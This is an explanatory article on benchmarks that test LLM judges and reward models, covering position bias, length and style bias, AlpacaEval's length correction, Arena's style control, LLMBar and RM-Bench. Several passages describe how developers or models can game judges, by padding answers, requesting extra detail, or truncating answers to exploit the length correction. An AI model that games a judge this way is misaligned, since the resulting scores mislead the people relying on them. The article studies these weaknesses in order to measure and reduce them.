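# Benchmarks for LLM judges: from tests of style and length bias to tests of reasoning

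## What a judge benchmark contains and how it is scored

A language model that grades the work of other language models is called a *judge*. It is given a question, one or two answers and an instruction such as "decide which answer is better", and it replies with a verdict, often after some written reasoning. A *reward model* instead takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for better answers. Both make mistakes, and judge benchmarks measure how often. Each benchmark is a collection of answers whose relative quality its builders have already decided, so anyone can compare a judge's verdicts with theirs.

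### Why judges need tests of their own

Human raters apply nuanced criteria, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so they are little use when a question has many good answers. An LLM judge works from a rubric in plain language, and a new task needs only a new rubric, as Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. In their tests, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per thousand judgments even at low reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* places LLM judges between programs and human graders. Programs are fast and reproducible but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form, while developers need human grades to calibrate the judge.

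Judges can be used to rank models. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two widely used tests of chat models, have a judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model.

Judges also supply a training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which each open-ended question comes with a list of weighted criteria, and the judge marks each one true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, if two criteria have weights of 3 and 2 and a fault has a weight of −1, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and commits the fault earns (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward responses more likely.

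A reward model needs no rubric. Its builders usually train it on pairs of responses in which one counts as better, and they fit its scores so that the probability of response 1 beating response 2 is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Only the gap between them matters: a gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Besides training, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, list data filtering and *best-of-N* among the uses of reward models. Best-of-N means drawing N answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score, and a judge can do the choosing too.

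In all of these jobs, the judge's errors affect whatever relies on its verdicts. If a judge favours long answers, a leaderboard built on it ranks long-winded models higher, and a model trained on its rewards learns to be long-winded. In best-of-N, drawing more answers raises the odds that a correct one is among them, but that helps only if the judge can pick it out. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) warn in *JudgeBench* that weak judges could become a bottleneck for this reason. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) point out in *JudgeSense* that even a judge that agrees well with people on average can flip its verdict on individual items when someone rewords the instruction.

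### One item and its label

In a made-up item, the question is "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers?" Response A gives 100. Response B mistakenly adds the even numbers and gives 110. The label marks A as better. The judge receives the question and both responses but not the label, and it scores a point if it picks A. Two responses with such a label are called a *response pair*, and the model that wrote them is the *generator*.

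What a benchmark measures depends heavily on where its labels come from. Crowd workers or ordinary users can vote for the response they prefer. JudgeSense takes its preference items from MT-Bench, an early benchmark of chat answers, and keeps only comparisons with at least two human votes and a clear majority. These votes reflect taste as well as quality, since voters chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Experts can also provide the labels, as they did for the summaries that JudgeSense takes from another collection, SummEval. Expert time is expensive, so experts tend to label items that have no simpler check.

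A program can label answers to the sum above without human votes by comparing the final answer with the known solution. If the answer is code, the program can run tests instead. This kind of label, called an *outcome label*, is easy to produce and doesn't depend on taste. But it covers only the end of the response, so a solution that happens to reach 100 through bad arithmetic gets the same label as a sound one.

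Many benchmarks mix labelling methods. Malik and colleagues use small programs to check instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual accuracy, they use two language models and keep a label only if both agree. Zhang and colleagues treat the majority vote of three stronger models as the truth. Majority-vote labels are convenient, but a judge's score against them measures only its agreement with the labelling models, including any errors they share.

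### Two responses at once, or one at a time

In *pairwise* judging, the judge is given two responses and picks the better one. In *single-response* judging, it is given one response and grades it, for example as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. Reward models score one response at a time, so a benchmark treats the response with the higher score as the model's choice.

When a judge scores each response individually, the scores often tie. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight responses, six of which receive the same reward of 0.8, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. Moving from true-or-false verdicts to a 0–10 scale reduced ties in all eight settings they compared.

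Pairwise judging largely avoids that problem but introduces *position bias*, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured this by having four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions, in both orders. Appearing first gave a response an advantage of 8.6 percentage points on average and 25 in the worst case.

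### Scoring in one order and in both

Benchmarks use two scoring rules because of position bias. *Single-order accuracy* is the share of pairs that the judge gets right when it sees each pair once. *Swapped-order accuracy* is the share that it gets right both times when it sees each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The second measure has several names, including "consistent accuracy" in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) and "pair accuracy" in *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025).

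The choice of rule affects scores enough that results from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. JudgeBench shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders, while the original version of PPE, a benchmark for reward models, uses one fixed order. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, scored judges on PPE in both orders and note that their results therefore differ from the published ones.

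Three imaginary judges, none of which knows anything about the subject, show what each rule picks up.

The first judge picks a response at random each time it is given a pair. It is right 50% of the time in one order, and right in both orders 25% of the time (½ × ½).

The second judge always picks the response shown first. If the benchmark puts the better response first in half of the pairs, this judge scores 50% when it sees each pair in only one order. When it sees each pair in both orders, it is right in exactly one of them, so its swapped-order accuracy is 0%.

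The third judge picks whichever response has more commas, so swapping the order of the responses doesn't change its choice. If commas are unrelated to correctness, it picks the correct response in half of the pairs and scores 50% under both rules.

| Imaginary judge | Single-order accuracy | Swapped-order accuracy | Same response chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
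| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Counts commas | 50% | 50% | 100% |

So swapping exposes guessing and position bias, but not a *style confound*, which is a difference in length, formatting or tone that correlates with the label. If the correct responses in a benchmark contained more commas, the third judge would score above 50% without assessing their content. The correlation can also run in the opposite direction. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried a simple length rule on several benchmarks, and it scored below chance on all of them because the better responses were more often shorter.

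The second judge's 50% also depends on whether the benchmark's builders mixed the order of the responses. An earlier version of JudgeSense put the correct response first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

Papers often quote 50% as the chance level even when they score in both orders. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as no better than random guessing on JudgeBench because it scored 51% with a simple prompt, but a coin-flipper would have scored 25%. Their scoring also gives the point to a judge that is right in one order and declares a tie in the other. Even under that rule, a judge that guesses independently each time can expect at most 33%, which it reaches by answering "first", "second" and "tie" equally often. GPT-4o's 51% is well above that.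 It is similar to the score of the comma-counter, or of a judge with some real ability and a good deal of position bias, and the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell which kind of judge it is.

For reward models, chance is 50% under either rule, because they score each response separately and the order of the responses doesn't affect the scores. This makes tables that include both judges and reward models hard to read, since a judge at 40% may distinguish good responses from bad ones better than a reward model at 50%.

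A paper is much more useful when it also reports *consistency*, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. If a judge always picks a winner, it is right in exactly one of the two orders on each pair where its choice flips. Its average single-order accuracy therefore equals its swapped-order accuracy plus half the share of flipped pairs. Xu and colleagues trained a small judge to ignore order, which raised its swapped-order accuracy on JudgeBench from 49.1% to 56.9% and its consistency from 68.9% to 81.1%. By this formula, its average single-order accuracy rose only from about 64.7% to 66.3%. Most of the gain in swapped-order accuracy thus came from greater consistency, which is worth having, rather than from spotting errors better.

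If a judge may declare ties, the consistency expected by chance depends on how often it declares wins, losses and ties (*mimeo*, 2026). Consistency on easy material also does not reliably predict consistency on hard material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that most of 16 judges flipped their verdicts more often on the harder JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, although two of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less.

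Some benchmarks offer more than two responses. Most of RewardBench 2 has one right answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%, which leaves more room between chance and a perfect score.

### How precise a score is

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builders might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

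$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, as Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs. A judge that gets 60% of them right has a standard error of 7.6 points, so the interval is about 15 points either way, from 45% to 75%. Over all 350 pairs in the benchmark, the same 60% would carry an interval of about 5 points either way. Here $n$ counts pairs; showing each pair in both orders does not double it.

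The formula is less reliable on small samples. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at scores of 0% or 100%, where it gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, for example, got all 42 JudgeBench coding pairs right. The Wilson interval for that score, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 92% to 100%.

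When two judges face the same pairs, Miller advises analysing the difference between them pair by pair. Judges tend to find the same pairs hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out. For two judges near 60% on 350 pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, this narrows the confidence interval on the difference from about ±7 points to about ±5. However, pairs built from the same question are not independent evidence, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

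### What "better" should mean

These scores depend on labels that mark one response as better, but "better" can mean at least three things. The response may follow the instructions more closely, be more correct, or have a style that people like more. A judge may be good at assessing one of these and poor at another.

Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should first prefer the response that tries to answer the question, then the one that is correct, and should consider style only if the responses are equal on both counts. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", a judge should prefer the wrong answer "Barcelona" to the true statement "1+1=2", which ignores the question. They argue that human raters depart from this order as questions get harder, because the raters can't check the reasoning and instead choose whichever response is longer or sounds more plausible.

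Ranking correctness above other qualities is useful to benchmark builders because, when one response is correct and the other is incorrect, the right verdict doesn't depend on taste. The ranking is more debatable as a general measure of quality. A long, useful answer with one small error would lose to a terse answer with none, which not every reader would want. The ranking also has no separate place for safety, even though the better response to a harmful request may be to refuse it.

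## Benchmarks that measure agreement with human preferences

The first tests of LLM judges appeared in 2023 and used people's choices as the standard. People chose the better answer from each pair of chatbot answers, and the tests measured how often a judge made the same choice. In two of four early tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

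### The first four tests

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with no training as a chat assistant. Fifty-eight labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. Another 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer.

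On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed it when they swapped the order of the answers, so the 85% covers only pairs on which GPT-4 was consistent. For first-turn answers, excluding ties left 859 of 1,343 comparisons. With ties included, the two rates fall to 66% and 63%.

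*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for studying how models learn from human feedback, used much closer pairs. One small LLaMA model answered each instruction twice, and 16 crowd workers chose between the two answers but could not declare a tie. The judge was a pool of 13 prompts spread over GPT-4 and two weaker OpenAI models. It matched the majority of three workers 65% of the time, while another worker matched it 66% of the time. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

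GPT-4 did worse on FairEval, a benchmark introduced in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). FairEval pairs answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to 80 questions. Three of the researchers labelled each pair as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 matched their majority label 52.7% of the time with the usual prompt, and 62.5% when it explained itself before scoring and the researchers averaged several scores from both orders of the answers. The individual researchers matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, a slightly inflated figure because each one's own vote counted towards the majority.

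LLMEval² is the largest of the four. In *Wider and Deeper LLM Networks are Fairer LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) sampled 2,553 human-labeled pairs from 15 datasets made for training reward models. To save money, they used GPT-3.5 to judge the full set. It scored 57% with FairEval's method and 60% when several copies judged from different angles and then read each other's verdicts. They tried GPT-4 only on a separate set of Chinese answers, where it scored 67% and humans agreed with each other 80% of the time.

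| Test | Judge | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement among people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties left out | GPT-4 | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| MT-Bench, ties counted | GPT-4 | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| AlpacaFarm | Pool of 13 prompts | 65% | 66% | 50% |
| FairEval | GPT-4 | 52.7–62.5% | 71.7% | 33% |
| LLMEval² | GPT-3.5 | 57–60% | not reported | 33% |

### How much the human labels are worth

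Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that many of the labels in AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench reflect personal taste, because the human agreement rates are 66% and 63% respectively, against a random baseline of 50%. They argue that a judge chosen for matching such labels may be unreliable on matters of fact.

The comparison is unfair to MT-Bench because its 63% counts ties, which lowers the chance baseline to 33%. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, AlpacaFarm's workers score 32 and MT-Bench's labellers about 45, or 62 without ties. AlpacaFarm's low figure is also partly due to its design. Workers had to choose between two answers from the same small model, which were often nearly identical and sometimes differed only in punctuation. Their instructions mentioned aesthetics as well as helpfulness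 and accuracy, and told them to decide in the end by their own preference. The objection of Zeng and colleagues therefore seems right for AlpacaFarm. Their own benchmark, LLMBar, uses pairs in which one answer clearly follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

### Why the field came to concentrate on length and style

A judge could agree with people partly because it shared their bias toward long answers. AlpacaFarm's human workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. For its simulated judges, the figures were 64% and 63%.

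People still tend to prefer longer responses when they compare newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built on votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. A response 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured responses that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

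Early tests also set strong models against weak ones. In MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairings. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of 80 pairs when Vicuna faced ChatGPT, but on only 4 of 80 when Vicuna faced the weaker Alpaca-13B. When one model is far better, its answer is likely to be more accurate, fluent and detailed, so a judge can pick the winner by any one of these qualities.

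Agreement rates hid large differences between judges. On Chatbot Arena votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. Zheng and colleagues then padded 23 answers by inserting a rephrased copy of each answer's numbered list above the original, which added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. Counting ties separates the judges' agreement rates more (64%, 53% and 54%), but still doesn't reveal that two of the three favor padded answers. Researchers needed pairs in which the worse answer looks better to detect this, and LLMBar and the later RM-Bench supply them.

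Training on human preferences was making models wordier. Dubois, Li and colleagues started with a model whose answers averaged 278 characters, fitted a reward model to crowd workers' choices, and used reinforcement learning to raise the model's reward scores. The average answer grew to between 496 and 683 characters, depending on how long the training ran, and the workers' judgments put the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model at 55%, up from 44%. Some of the extra text was false. The original model's answer to "Who made Berlin?" was that the German people did, while the trained model's answer was a paragraph of history that described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. The researchers could not tell whether training had improved the model's knowledge or faithfulness. Length alone was not enough to win, since answers from LLaMA without any tuning averaged 950 characters and won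 6.5% of the time.

A model could move up the AlpacaEval leaderboard by writing longer answers. The benchmark has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline, so the baseline's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate rose to 64.3% when it was asked to answer "with as much detail as possible" and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 15.8% that a version of GPT-4 scored with its ordinary answers.

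Developers could also tailor models to human voters. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's past verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts

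$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The first two terms, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, stand for the general strength of the models. The $\tanh$ term covers length: $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the effect. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others ($\gamma_x$) and for models coping differently with the hard ones.

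The corrected win rate is the regression's average prediction over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose that, on one instruction, the length term is +0.6 and the other terms add up to −0.4. The regression predicts a 55% chance of winning at the actual lengths, $\sigma(0.2)$, but 40% at equal length, $\sigma(-0.4)$.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was prompted to be brief or detailed. Before the correction, a tuned version of the open model Mistral had a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a GPT-4 version whose answers were less than half as long. Afterward the two were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

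Removing a judge's preference for length brings its verdicts closer to those of voters, even though the voters also like longer answers. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias in its data. But once it became a public leaderboard, models could gain more from the judge's bias than they probably could have from people's.

Developers can game the correction too. If they cut every answer to a few characters, except good ones about as long as the baseline's, the regression attributes the losses to brevity. This raised the score of a set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ small reduced the gain, but the score was still 12.2%.

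### Chatbot Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a strength $\beta$ to each one, so that the gap between two strengths predicts who wins the vote, much as the gap between two scores does for a reward model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group then running the site, adds four style features to that regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The model becomes

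$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $k$ divided by their total, then put on a common scale so that the weights $\gamma_k$ are comparable. Because of the division, 20 extra tokens matter little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02) but a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33).

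Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, which means that one unit of $z$ raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. Lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, which means that much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contain them. In the corrected ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

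LMSYS warns that these are observational estimates. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression that attributes the votes to length will then underrate models that explain their work. The effects also vary with the task. In August 2025 LMArena, as the site was then called, made the plain ranking the default again for search questions because style worked differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The site, now called Arena, publishes four of its leaderboards both with and without style control.

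Both corrections apply to leaderboards and don't change the judge. They use thousands of verdicts to estimate how much length helped each model on average. A developer who uses the same judge for best-of-N selection still gets biased verdicts.

### What agreement can and cannot show

High agreement is good evidence that a judge can stand in for users on ordinary questions, and most questions that people bring to a chatbot are ordinary. Scale AI rated the majority of its users' prompts 3 or lower on a five-point difficulty scale, which means someone with a high school or undergraduate education could answer them. Only 4% were reasoning tasks. Versions of Claude that think at length before answering did better on the harder prompts, but there were too few of these prompts to raise the models' rank.

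Agreement is a much weaker measure of correctness. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's voters may judge by surface features rather than qualities that are harder to measure, such as factual accuracy. A judge that does the same will agree with the voters. Even on ten math questions from MT-Bench, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. It could make this mistake on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. When Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem first and gave it that solution as a reference, the failures dropped to 3.

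A training experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. With GPT-4 as judge, a small Vicuna model tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations scored 5.95 out of 10, almost the same as the 6.00 for a version tuned on the full collection. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, it scored 37.3%, about ten points below the other version's 47.1%. *Style Outweighs Substance* likewise found that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

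Human preference is arguably a good target for a chat assistant. Zheng and colleagues call it a direct measure of how useful a chatbot is in open-ended conversation, and their experiment also supports this view. Before any chat training, the small model scored 35.2% on MMLU and 2.74 with the judge. Tuning on the selected conversations more than doubled the score from the judge but added only two points on MMLU, so MMLU alone would have missed most of what made the model usable. Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of test.

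Human preference seems like the right standard for a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of MT-Bench's own tasks, because the quality of such a post depends on little more than whether readers like it. The standard is less convincing when people want an answer they can't check. Someone who votes for a confident but wrong answer about a medicine would presumably take the vote back on learning of the mistake, so the original vote was a poor label even of what users want.

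## Controlled tests of resistance to length and style

To measure how much a judge depends on length or formatting, rather than correct a leaderboard for it afterwards, researchers have to control the answers the judge sees. Some write pairs in which the worse answer looks better, so a judge that relies on appearance picks the wrong one. Others change an answer's length, layout or tone while keeping its content fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. Because they know how the answers differ, researchers can identify the cause of a wrong verdict with more confidence than they could from a regression on votes.

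### LLMBar: wrong answers that look better

LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues released in 2023, has 419 pairs of responses, each with one response that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. The 100 *natural* pairs come from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², and the researchers edited or discarded any pair without an objectively better response. The other 319 pairs are *adversarial*. Their wrong responses come from four sources and tend to have a more polished tone or a better layout than the correct ones.

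| Adversarial set | Pairs | Source of the wrong response | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, best prompt overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to GPT-4's variation on the instruction | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write a good-looking but unhelpful or incorrect answer | 76.6% | 72.3% |
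| Manual | 46 | The researchers | 75.0% | 83.7% |

For a Neighbor pair, a program searches the dataset for the instruction most similar to the original, with a cap on similarity so that the two ask for different things. A small LLaMA model writes the correct response by answering the original instruction. The wrong response is the dataset's own answer to the neighbouring instruction, usually written by a stronger model or a person. For example, if the instruction were "Suggest three names for a bakery" and its neighbour were "Suggest three slogans for a bakery", the judge would have to prefer three dull names to three lively slogans.

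GPTOut is small because most of the deliberately unhelpful answers GPT-4 wrote for it turned out to be either correct or obviously wrong. Zeng and colleagues warn that a GPT-4 judge may have an unfair advantage on answers that GPT-4 wrote.

They then removed the easy candidates. Four judges built on ChatGPT compared each adversarial pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. Team members who had not built the benchmark labelled a sample of 80 pairs, two people to a pair, and agreed on 94%. MT-Bench's labellers agreed on 81% even when ties were excluded, so taste probably affects LLMBar's labels much less.

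With a prompt that asked only for the better response, GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time on natural pairs and 73.1% on adversarial ones. Both figures are single-order accuracies averaged over the two orders, and the adversarial figure is also averaged over the four sets. GPT-4 chose the same response in both orders on 89% of adversarial pairs. This implies that it was right in both orders on 67.6% of them (its swapped-order accuracy) and wrong in both on 21.4%. Position bias therefore explains only a small part of its mistakes.

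With some prompts, weaker judges built on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-70B and Falcon-180B scored below 50% on adversarial pairs, which is worse than chance. ChatGPT's low scores were almost guaranteed, because the filter kept only pairs on which ChatGPT judges were right at most half the time. But two reward models from AlpacaFarm, which were not used in the filtering, scored 31% and 38% on adversarial pairs, compared with 68% and 70% on natural pairs.

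Small models trained specifically as judges had the same weakness. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of them in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, and they scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on LLMBar's adversarial sets. One of the four, JudgeLM, had scored 82.4% on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that such judges do well on their own test sets by picking up superficial features of the training data. The low LLMBar scores fit that explanation, though LLMBar also differs from those test sets in its instructions and labels.

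On FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found little difference between judge models or between prompts, but they found clear differences in both on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. This makes LLMBar more useful than the other three for choosing a judge that can tell whether a response does what the user asked. It is less useful for estimating how often a judge will err in ordinary work, because the researchers chose its pairs to be misleading.

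### What better prompts recovered

The simplest improvement was adding a short list of rules to the prompt, such as one telling the judge to put honest execution of the instruction ahead of other qualities. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Zeng and colleagues then tried several additions to the rules. In one, GPT-4 first wrote its own answer to use as a reference and a set of criteria for a good response to the particular instruction. In another, it judged the pair in both orders and, if the verdicts conflicted, reread its two explanations and chose one verdict.

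The last column below is worked out from the two before it.

| Prompt for GPT-4, adversarial pairs | Single-order accuracy | Same response chosen in both orders | Swapped-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| Rules, explanation before verdict | 76.6% | 87.6% | 70.4% |
| Rules, own criteria and reference answer | 82.8% | 88.2% | 76.9% |
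| Rules, both orders reconciled | 80.3% | 96.8% | 78.7% |

Using the criteria and reference answer gives the highest single-order accuracy and recovers about ten of the twenty points that GPT-4 lost between natural and adversarial pairs. Reconciling the two orders gives the highest swapped-order accuracy. The better prompts differ by only two or three points on 319 pairs, so neither ranking is reliable. The gain from the rules alone is larger and more credible.

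Asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict erased more than half of the improvement from the rules. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the explanations often favored the better-looking response more strongly. A judge of that generation could evidently reach a wrong verdict by first listing the merits of an attractive answer and then following that list.

Accuracy on GPTOut fell from 76.6% to 72.3% with the prompt that performed best overall. That set has only 47 pairs, so the drop may be noise. The prompt may also be less suited to GPTOut, where a wrong response can answer the right question incorrectly. The judge's own reference answer helps detect such an error only if that answer is correct. In Neighbor and GPTInst, the wrong response answers a different question, and the judge can detect the mismatch using its own criteria and answer.

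### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how much reward models depend on style when the two answers in a pair differ only slightly in substance. Many earlier benchmarks paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, but in RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses for 1,043 of the 1,327 prompts.

The source of the errors varies by subject. For the 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, given 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence, inserted a factual error into it. Human annotators confirmed that the original was correct and that the altered version contained the error. For each of 529 mathematics problems and 228 coding problems, the researchers drew many answers from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed, so the model made these errors without being told to. The remaining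 441 prompts concern safety. Some are harmless requests that sound alarming, and the wrong response refuses them. The others are harmful requests, and the wrong response, written by an uncensored Llama model, complies with them.

Each response then comes in three styles. The most elaborate is GPT-4o's usual style, which is detailed and formatted with Markdown (plain-text codes for headings, bold type and lists). GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in the detailed plain style and 423 with Markdown.

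With three versions of the correct response and three of the wrong one, every prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

*Easy accuracy* is the average over the three cells in which the correct response is more elaborate than the incorrect one, so a preference for elaborate answers helps. *Hard accuracy* is the average over the three cells in which the correct response is less elaborate, so that preference hurts. *Normal accuracy* is the average over the diagonal, where both responses have the same style.

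A correct and an incorrect response can differ by a single word, as in an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response explains in one sentence that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which the cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. One wrong response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Another repeats that error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, gave the correct response a score of 4.48, the shorter wrong response 4.47 and the longer wrong response 4.66.

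So the correct word raised the reward by 0.01, and the empty clause raised it by 0.19. The formula that turns reward gaps into probabilities gives the correct response a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong one (a gap of 0.01) and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer one (a gap of −0.18). An accuracy score counts the first comparison as a success and the second as a failure, though neither gap suggests that the reward model responded to whether the physics was correct.

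Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, 70.1%, scoring 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. In the hard comparisons, the wrong response was the more elaborate, and the model's accuracy was slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
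|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Imaginary model that sees only style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy of the 20 models with the best averages, but it does worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones. It seems to prefer the plainer response, which is also a bias but raises its accuracy on hard comparisons. Hard accuracy alone can therefore make a model look less biased than it is. A model unaffected by style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy is the better measure of style bias.

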